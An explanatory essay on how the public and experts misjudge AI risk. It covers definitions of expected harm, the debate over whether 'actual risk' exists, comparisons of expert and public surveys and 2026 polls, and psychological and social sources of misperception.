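# Perceived and actual AI risk: how lay and expert judgements err, whether the errors cancel, and what this means for priorities

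## What perceived and actual AI risk mean

The public and experts often disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, and either or both may be wrong. Suppose the public judges fraud committed with AI to be four times as harmful as it is, while the experts who advise a government judge it to be a quarter as harmful as it is. Whether a society that listens to both groups ends up about right depends partly on how large the two errors are and which group has more influence. It also depends on whether a risk has a true size that people can get wrong.

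### Risk, expected harm and kinds of error

"Risk" can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, or its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm (Sven Ove Hansson, *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, 2005). If a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, people use the word for the cancer, the smoking and the 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists probability and expectation value as meanings of "risk", and adds that analysts commonly measure severity by the number of people killed.

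When comparing judgements of risk, it helps to consider both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. In Hansson's example, 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death in an operation, so the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Expected harms can also be added: a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one give 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths.

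Perceived risk is how likely and how harmful a person or group judges an outcome to be. Actual risk is the probability and severity that the best available evidence supports, together with the uncertainty in that evidence. The misperception factor is perceived expected harm divided by actual expected harm. A factor above 1 means overestimation, and one below 1 means underestimation. In the opening example, the public's factor is 4 and the experts' is 0.25.

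People can misjudge both the size of risks and how risks compare with each other. In an invented example, fraud with cloned voices is certain to cost $2 billion this year. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, so its expected harm is $1 billion. Two people, Anna and Ben, both misjudge these risks.

| Expected harm this year | Voice-cloning fraud | Attack on a power grid | Total |
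|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Anna's judgement | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Ben's judgement | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

Anna makes a level error, because she doubles both estimates but keeps their proportions right. Ben makes a ranking error, because his total is correct but he has the two harms in the wrong order. If each of them divided a safety budget in proportion to expected harm, Anna would ask for too much money but split it well, while Ben would ask for the right amount but give the grid two thirds of it instead of one third. A society can therefore be about right on overall AI risk and still work on the wrong things.

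A group's errors can include both noise and bias. Noise makes some guesses too high and others too low, so it averages out as more people join. Bias is error that the members share, perhaps because they all read the same news, and enlarging the group does not reduce it.

Hansson points out that expected harm omits some of what matters about a risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both come to one expected death, but a person can have moral reasons to treat one as worse. Advocates of precaution give extra weight to large, improbable accidents. Someone who does this for catastrophic AI risks (around a million deaths or more, though studies set different thresholds) has not necessarily misjudged them, because they may accept the same estimates as other people but weigh them differently.

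### Three yardsticks for actual AI risk

Hansson contrasts a gambler at a roulette table, who can calculate every probability, with an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The explorer knows there are tigers and snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and there may be dangerous species nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks decisions about new technologies are usually more like the explorer's, and he calls the habit of treating them like the gambler's "the tuxedo syndrome". AI is a new technology in this sense. Three kinds of evidence bear on how risky it is, and each has a known defect.

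Recorded harms are the most certain of the three, since they have happened, but they cover only the past. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1990) argues in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks* that accident records for a new technology probably understate its danger, because some kinds of accident have not had time to occur. An accident with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in ten years (0.98^10), so a decade without one is likely even if the risk is serious. Hansson makes the same point about nuclear reactors, which have had too few severe accidents to give a probability for any particular type of reactor.

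Capability tests measure what an AI system can do when testers ask it to, for example whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software. They don't measure the probability of harm, which also depends on whether someone wants to cause it, gets access to the system, carries out the remaining work and gets past any defences. Nuclear engineers tried to estimate the risk of rare accidents in a similar way, by multiplying the probabilities of each event in a chain, and Hansson explains why confidence in the method fell. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000 (his article prints 25,000, apparently a slip). But that holds only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew could ruin both valves. Nor can anyone list every chain of events that ends in an accident. Two safeguards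 on an AI system could also share a weakness, so people who estimate risk from a capability test may guess too high or too low.

In a forecast, informed people estimate the probability of the harm directly. This works well enough for ordinary events, because after many forecasts researchers can count how often the events happened. They can't yet do this for rare or distant harms. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. Nobody can score either forecast before 2100 unless a catastrophe happens first. If none happens by then, the result will barely separate the two forecasters, because both gave that outcome at least a 90% chance.

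Hansson thinks it essential to distinguish experts' probability estimates from probabilities based on observed frequencies, partly because people tend to be overconfident in their own estimates. A claim that the public overestimates some AI harm is much stronger if the record of harms supports it than if it rests only on a lower expert estimate.

The size of a risk also depends on what people do about it. Hansson notes that the same technology can be far more dangerous in one organisation than in another with a better attitude to safety, and Shrader-Frechette adds that perceptions can change the probabilities. If an AI harm has a 10% chance of occurring under present practice, and planned safeguards would prevent nine cases in ten, the risk after mitigation is 1%. A worried citizen who says 10% and an engineer who says 1% may both be right, if the citizen assumes that nothing changes and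 the engineer assumes that the safeguards work. If the safeguards get built because of the citizen's worry, the absence of harm afterwards does not show that the worry was exaggerated.

### The dispute over whether "actual risk" exists

Some researchers reject the idea of actual risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, accepts that dangers are real but writes that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk.'" In his view, people invented the concept of risk to cope with danger and uncertainty, and experts rely on judgement at every stage of an estimate, from deciding which harms to include to choosing a model of how exposure causes illness. The abstract of *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) likewise states that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed." A section title in a guide from the National Academies, the American scientific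 advisory body, calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived.

Slovic's best example is coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less dangerous measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to prefer the first measure, while a union leader has reason to prefer the second. Both measures count deaths rather than years of life lost, so they treat the deaths of old and young people as equal. The same choice arises with AI, where the rate of harmful answers per million conversations could fall while the total number of harmful answers rises because more people use the systems.

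But this example doesn't fully support Slovic's conclusion. Whether to count deaths per ton or per worker is a question of values, but once someone has chosen a measure, whether deaths have risen is a question of fact. A person who thought deaths per ton had risen would be mistaken.

Shrader-Frechette's position is more interesting because she accepts so much of the sceptical case. She criticises what she calls the "Expert-Judgment Strategy", the assumption that experts grasp real risk while the public has only perceptions. She says that estimates of "actual" risk typically vary by a factor of between a hundred and a million. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that people exposed to wood products treated with formaldehyde could face a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 over ten years. Experts at the Harvard School of Public Health called the assessment premature and the true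 risk uncertain. Other experts, including scientists at the American Cancer Society, thought the agency's figure was too low. None of these groups could observe the actual risk directly and use it to check the public's perceptions.

She also argues that laypeople often mean something different by "risk". When they call a technology a "high risk", they may be thinking of their lack of consent or a threat to civil liberties, as well as the chance of being killed. If so, a difference between their answer and an expert's is not always an error about probability. This matters for AI surveys because "very concerned" describes an attitude and cannot simply be converted into a probability.

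One of her weaker reasons is that all risks are perceived risks, because we would not know of a hazard that no one perceived. This confuses what exists with what people know. Asbestos, for example, was killing workers before anyone knew it did.

But Shrader-Frechette still thinks some estimates are better than others. As she reads them, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky concluded that one estimate is as good as another, because all risks are perceived and therefore relative. She replies that this would follow only if there were no way to assess perceptions, and we can assess them by comparing them with observed frequencies and by checking how well they predict and explain. Nobody can confirm the exact size of a risk before the event happens, but some estimates fit the evidence better than others. The abstract of her book *Risk and Rationality* describes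 a similar middle position, "scientific proceduralism", which holds that risk evaluation can be objective even though all its rules carry values. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, also finds both extreme views untenable and concludes that risk involves facts and values together.

Shrader-Frechette advises negotiating, with informed consent and compensation for the people exposed, instead of arguing over who sees the real risk. She cites a dispute between the EPA and five New York utility companies over fish in the Hudson River. More than a decade of study, costing tens of millions of dollars, failed to settle the long-term effects on the fish, and the parties finally compromised. But the credit a company received for shutting down a generating unit depended on how much that unit contributed to the death rate of striped bass, so the negotiators still needed estimates, and more accurate ones would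 have helped them.

The reply seems right to me... <br>

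## How far the public and experts differ on AI risk

The public usually sees more risk in AI than AI researchers do. The gap is wide for job losses, self-driving cars and human extinction. But one survey found no gap for bias in AI systems, and another found that researchers saw more risk of it than the public did. People who study the dangers of AI professionally also give some very high estimates of risk.

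### Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered US voters. All the experts had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, both groups read descriptions of 18 harms that advanced AI might cause "in the next decade or two", ranging from a loss of privacy to human extinction. For each harm, they used one slider to rate its likelihood from 0% to 100% and another to rate its impact on society from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

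Voters rated both the likelihood and the impact of AI risks higher than experts did. The difference was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood (0.65 against 0.31 in the researchers' statistical model). The two groups disagreed more about the level of risk than about how the risks ranked. Both thought AI much less likely to bring down civilisation than to disrupt the economy or erode privacy, and both thought the fall of civilisation would do more harm. The main exception to this similar ranking was deliberate misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, which voters ranked higher among the risks than experts did. Voters also thought existential risks more likely, and more of them wanted to slow AI development.

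Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is "indeterminate" which group is wrong. Experts may play down dangers that their own work creates, or emotive subjects such as terrorism may alarm voters. For the expert sample, the researchers emailed 8,000 conference authors and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so unusually worried or unusually relaxed respondents could have shifted the result.

In Germany, the differences between the two groups were less clear-cut. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "destroys many jobs", and rated how likely, how risky and how useful each development was, and how good or bad it was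 overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

On average, the academics rated the risk lower than the public did (19 against 35), although they thought the AI developments were more likely (25 against 13). They saw far less risk in AI that drives cars (−11 against 36) or decides on medical treatments (13 against 46). But they saw more risk than the public in AI that favours certain groups of people (62 against 38), writes news by itself (70 against 50) or watches how people behave in public (62 against 46). Only about 25 academics rated each statement, so the figures for single statements are rough.

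For these ratings, Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each development would be "for yourself personally". They also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely followed the personal ones. An AI academic may have less to lose from AI than a lorry driver does, so both could rate their own risk accurately and still disagree.

The researchers then estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit influenced each person's overall view of AI. Among the academics, benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk (coefficients of 0.62 and −0.20). Among the public, it counted about twice as much (0.70 and −0.36). The researchers conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does, but this depends on the analysis. When they compared the 71 statements instead of people, risk carried almost the same weight in both groups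 (−0.48 for academics and −0.50 for the public), though benefit still counted for more among the academics.

The widest gaps come from a pair of American surveys conducted in 2024, which Pew Research Center published in 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In these surveys, 51% of the public and 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. On job losses, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned, compared with 25% of experts. Among experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

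The groups agreed on other subjects. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias. Slightly more experts than members of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). Both groups more often feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and majorities of both lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A politician who heard only that the public is "more worried than the experts" would miss their agreement on regulation.

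### American opinion in 2026

Concern about AI in daily life rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has changed little since. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

The total held steady, but between 2023 and 2026 the concerned share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Members of both parties saw the same advances in AI, so new evidence about the technology probably cannot explain all of this difference. People did become more pessimistic about jobs. The share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%, and a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar share, 70%,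 expecting AI to reduce job opportunities.

Other polls found similar concern using different questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

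Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys to check whether question wording explained the negative views of AI. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. Wording did change the percentages, because when pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it, as 37% did in Pew's survey, and fewer give a positive or negative one. The direction of public opinion therefore seems secure, although no single percentage measures its strength.

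Wording matters much more for the most extreme risk. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Politico commissioned a poll the same month that gave respondents several levels of risk to choose from (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). In October, ABC News and the Washington Post asked which consequences of AI were a "high risk" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll on whether registered voters thought extinction was likely. YouGov asked about extinction from "a technology" without naming AI.

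| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Roser |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| High risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
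| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

A person who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could consistently say that they are very concerned, that the risk is moderate and that extinction is not likely. They would count towards the 73% but not the 27%. So the polls need not conflict, but they don't show what probability the typical American has in mind.

Differences in sampling may account for some of the spread. Roser leaves out polls that use opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random. But Quinnipiac and Ipsos, which ran the ABC poll, both recruit at random, so the 40-point gap between their results probably comes mainly from differences in their questions.

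Fear of extinction does not make AI a priority either. In the poll that Jain reports, from May and June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. AI ranked higher in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, where its harm to politics came third and its harm to the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The two results are compatible, because people can fear AI without considering it one of their top two issues.

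The polls also give a rough idea of which AI risks worry people most. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of it causing extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will harm people on its own, and even more worry that people will use it to harm others.

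### AI risk specialists and forecasters

Most of the experts discussed so far build or study AI systems. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues instead questioned 272 people from 37 countries who work on the harms of AI, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

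For each of 24 risks, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments kept to their present practices.

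| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm within five years, under present practice |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

The specialists also estimated the risks in a future with practical, affordable safeguards. Their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competition. No estimate fell below 5%.

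A loss of just over $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, so the figures do not mean that specialists see a one in five chance of AI killing a million people by 2030. Someone who expected a wave of very expensive cyberattacks, with few deaths, could also give a high number. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that in a year. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them.

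The panel may also not represent all experts. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers, and each specialist rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as verified frequencies.

Forecasters have assigned much lower probabilities to much worse outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on particular risks and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, but not necessarily much knowledge of AI) estimated the chances of various disasters. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a catastrophe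 meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as in the Delphi study.

Research on long-range forecasts, including this tournament, has found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes significantly higher probabilities than superforecasters do. So experts can be less alarmed than the public but more alarmed than superforecasters. The superforecasters' record on other questions does not settle who is right about AI.

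Earlier surveys of experts, such as the AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, mostly asked about the danger of AI as a whole. Their results give some idea of how much risk researchers perceive, but can't show whether they would rank bias above cyberattacks. The Delphi study separates the risks, so it can be used to compare them.

### Where the gap changes direction

The next table combines these comparisons. Pew's figures are the share of people who are highly concerned or lack confidence, and the figures from Brauner and colleagues are ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

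| Which experts | Subject | Public | Experts | Who sees more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 18 harms to society, on average | Higher | Lower | Public |
| AI experts (Pew Research Center) | Job losses | 56% | 25% | Public |
| AI experts (Pew Research Center) | Bias | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| AI experts (Pew Research Center) | Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | Experts, slightly |
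| AI experts at private companies (Pew Research Center) | Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 39% | Public |
| AI experts at universities (Pew Research Center) | Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | Neither |
| AI academics (Brauner and colleagues) | AI decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 | Public |
| AI academics (Brauner and colleagues) | AI favours certain groups | 38 | 62 | Experts |
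| People who have worked in technology (YouGov) | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% | 43% | Neither |
| AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years | No public sample | 21% | Unknown |

Pew's question about companies gives the clearest evidence that the choice of experts matters. Experts at universities are as sceptical as the public, while experts at companies are 20 points less so. Both comparisons use the same wording and public sample, so Pew could have made the gap larger or smaller by interviewing more experts from one kind of employer. The experts' views also differed by gender, with 24% of women but 11% of men more concerned than excited about AI.

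The gap between experts and the public also depends on the type of risk. Experts tend to be less worried than the public about machines taking over human tasks, and as worried or more worried about unfairness and false information, but the pattern is loose. Pew found a 31-point gap on jobs, while German academics and the German public gave almost the same risk ratings (46 and 49), and the academics thought it more likely that AI would destroy many jobs. The American voters stood out for their fear of misuse, yet the German academics saw more risk in criminal misuse than the German public did (78 against 68). These studies differed in country, question and choice of experts, so we can't tell from them which of these explains the different results.

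### Why a gap does not reveal who is wrong

Suppose the public gives some harm a 20% chance, experts give it 5%, and everyone agrees on how bad it would be. The public's misperception factor is then four times the experts', whatever the actual risk is.

| Actual probability | Public's factor | Experts' factor | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2.5 | Both overestimate |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | The public overestimates |
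| 10% | 2 | 0.5 | The public overestimates and the experts underestimate |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | The experts underestimate |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.125 | Both underestimate |

A survey of the two groups shows only the ratio between the factors, so finding the right row requires evidence about the harm itself. Agreement between the groups doesn't show that they are right, because both can make the same mistake. For example, 55% of both groups worry about bias, but this doesn't show that 55% is the appropriate share, or even what an appropriate share would be.

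Even the ratio is hard to get in practice, because the surveys measure different things. Concern has no unit, and a person's concern about a risk can differ from their own estimate of its harm. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 when specialists picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when specialists in each area estimated severity. Some of the difference may come from who rated which risks, but Saeri and colleagues also suggest that their severity scale missed some of what experts care about.

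The numbers on a rating scale have no fixed meaning. The German public gave AI that "destroys humanity" a personal risk rating of 42 and criminal misuse of AI a rating of 68. Nobody thinks extinction would harm them less than crime would, so some people must have lowered the extinction rating because it seemed unlikely, although a separate question asked about likelihood. Others may have rated only how bad it would be. The impact slider in the American study has a similar weakness, since "major" might mean a thousand deaths to one person and a million to another. Some of the large gap between voters and experts on impact could come from using "major" differently.

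Probabilities are comparable only when they describe the same event over the same period. If the risk of extinction stayed constant from year to year, a 3% chance between 2023 and 2100 would be about 0.2% per five years. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is about a hundred times higher. But a $100 billion cyberattack is a far smaller event than extinction, so the same person could hold both beliefs.

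A share of people can also be mistaken for a probability. 33% of Americans see a high risk of extinction, but this does not mean that Americans put the risk at 33%. Averages can mislead too, because they may match nobody's estimate. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and a tenth expert gives it 90%, the average is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report averages, and they say that their specialists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

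Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to a fair test, because they asked the public and experts for the probability of the same events over the same period. But their second slider didn't measure harm in deaths or dollars, so nobody can multiply the two answers to get an expected harm. A better survey would ask both groups how likely a harm is to cause more than a given number of deaths or dollars in damage by a given date, and would include some harms that researchers can check within a few years.

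## How the public comes to misjudge AI risk

Few people have seen any statistics on the harms of AI. When a pollster asks them how risky AI is, their answer depends on what they have heard or experienced, which parts of it they recall, how it makes them feel, and how they turn that feeling into a number or a word such as "concerned". Errors can enter at each step, and not all of them make AI seem more dangerous than it is.

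### What people hear and experience

The news has given people a mixed picture of AI. Fast and Horvitz (2017) analysed three decades of New York Times coverage and found more positive than negative reporting, although fears of losing control of AI had grown in the later years. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews this study and a newer analysis of headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that coverage became more negative after ChatGPT launched.

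People also learn about AI by using it, and this teaches them more about some failures than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 everyday scenarios involving Waso, a fictional chatbot. In one, the participant asks Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. About half the participants read only the task and had to describe something that could go wrong. The rest also read about a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with nuts in it, and rated how likely something similar was to happen in real life.

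Participants mostly thought of failures that a user can see in the chatbot's answers. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 28% of responses about what could go wrong, and made-up information in 27%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. One participant explained a high opinion of AI by calling it "non biased and fact based".

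By contrast, the participants who read about a failure tended to think that failures in how people use AI were more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read about students getting a chatbot to write their essays rated this very likely. So people can consider a risk likely once someone describes it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. This may help explain why American voters worried so much about terrorists using AI when a survey described the danger to them.

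People can fail to mention a risk without underestimating its probability. Li and colleagues also point out that most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have kept people from thinking about malicious users. 93% of the participants already used generative AI. The few who didn't were more likely to mention data collection, so a sample with more non-users might have missed different risks.

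### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe this shortcut, the availability heuristic, in *Availability*. It often works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But a recent news story or a frightening film can also make an event easy to recall, and people then overestimate how common it is.

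The best-known evidence comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The table shows some average estimates from a group of 39 people, who first learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The last column gives the misperception factor.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Misperception factor |
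|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism (a form of food poisoning) | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes, those that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, and underestimated deaths from more common ones. They thought floods killed slightly more people than asthma, but asthma killed nine times as many.

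Besides availability, the errors may also arise because people can barely tell which causes are common. Their estimates would then bunch together in the middle, too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. The starting figure also influenced the answers. A second group learned instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, and they gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore looked for causes of death that people judged to be more or less common than this general pattern predicted. Estimates were relatively high for tornadoes, floods and homicide, and relatively low for asthma, diabetes and heart disease. Homicide shows why level errors and ranking errors need separate treatment. People guessed fewer than half the true number of homicides, but still wrongly ranked homicide above suicide. The local newspaper may have contributed to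 this ranking error, since it reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides. It reported no deaths from diabetes. Asking participants to avoid these biases did not help.

The evidence that the media make people overestimate dramatic risks is weaker than many textbooks suggest. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes of death too much coverage compared with undramatic ones. But people reliably ranked the dramatic causes too high only in the 1978 data, and the three datasets together favoured there being no such effect. His further analyses suggest that people rely more on cases among their friends and relatives than on those in the media. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so his result casts doubt on a ranking error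 but not on the finding that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

Friends and relatives may be a less useful guide to the risks of AI than to those of disease. Most people know someone with asthma or diabetes, but an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never find out that it was biased, so their friends won't hear about it either. Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, so people who think about one must rely on arguments and imagination. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that the "wonderful stories" in books about highly advanced AI make its dangers easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show that the greatest risk lies there. How easily people can picture an outcome is poor evidence that the risk is large or that it is small.

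### Dread, unfamiliarity and dislike

Psychologists such as Slovic ask people to rate how risky many hazards are, then look for the features that go with high ratings. Two of the most important are dread and unfamiliarity. People tend to dread hazards that they did not choose, that they cannot control and that could kill many people at once. A hazard seems unfamiliar when it is new or poorly understood, or when its effects take years to appear. Driving has few of these features, because drivers choose to drive and feel in control of the car. An AI system that escapes human control would have nearly all of them.

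Research on AI fits this pattern. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study combining earlier results) by Krieger and colleagues, who found that familiarity and trust are associated with lower perceived risk from AI systems built for particular tasks. In the survey by Li and colleagues, most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI, while users' opinions were overwhelmingly positive. Neither result shows that familiarity causes the difference, since people who dislike AI may avoid it.

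Familiarity can also make people too relaxed. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 1,000 health questions. Someone who has asked 100 such questions has about a 90% chance of never having received dangerous advice (0.999^100), so they can learn little about the risk from their own good experience. Yet if a million people each ask one question, about 1,000 of them will get dangerous advice.

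People also judge a technology's risks and benefits by how much they like it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. A technology they dislike tends to seem both riskier and less useful. Someone who reads about a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition may come to doubt that the technology can find missing children, although the story contained no information about that. Conversely, a person who loves using AI may underestimate its risks because its benefits are so obvious to them.

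In Brauner and colleagues' survey of the German public, perceived risks and benefits together explained 96% of the variation in how good or bad each AI development seemed overall. These overall ratings had no significant relation to how likely people thought the developments were. So a survey that asks only whether AI is good or bad may reveal little about how likely people think particular developments are.

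But a link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit does not prove that people are mistaken. One statement in the survey was that AI destroys humanity, which would be both dangerous and useless, so even accurate ratings of every statement could show this link. A better test would tell people only about a technology's benefits and check whether they then lowered their estimate of its risks.

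### Harms of different sizes

Feelings respond weakly to the size of a harm. Few people would find a disaster that kills a million people a thousand times as upsetting as one that kills a thousand. The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) suggest that this affects judgements of AI. In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how significant various outcomes would be if they occurred. They gave existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) about the same rating as immediate risks such as bias and misinformation.

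The scale itself may cause part of this, since someone who has given mass unemployment an 8 has only two points left for extinction. But if people do judge very large harms as little worse than moderate ones, they can overestimate the probability of a disaster and still underestimate its expected harm. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, which gives 1 million expected deaths. A citizen thinks it has a 10% chance, but judges it only about as bad as a disaster that kills 1 million. The citizen's perceived expected harm is then 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the actual figure, so the misperception factor is 0.1 even though the citizen's probability estimate is ten times too high.

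### How concern spreads through society

The explanation so far covers how a person might misjudge a risk alone, but people mostly hear about AI from each other. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause strong public concern and have large effects on society. Kasperson later applied the idea to low levels of radiation in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012).

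If a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, most people will learn of the crash only through signals, such as a video or a headline. These signals pass through what Kasperson and Renn call amplification stations, which include scientists, the news media, cultural groups and friends. At each station someone decides what to pass on and how to interpret it. An engineer may explain that a sensor failed, a newspaper may lead with the video, and a campaigner may present the crash as a warning about all AI.

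People then act on what they have heard. Some stop using the taxis and others demand a ban. As a result, the city suspends the service, investors sell their shares, and patients trust medical AI less. These secondary impacts can do more damage than the crash did, and they can become news themselves and start the process again. The framework has two stages at which a risk can grow, first as information passes between people and then as society responds.

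The same process can make a risk seem smaller. If a system wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people, there may be no video or dramatic moment. Journalists may ignore the story, and each victim may assume they were unlucky. Few people then demand a correction, so the error continues.

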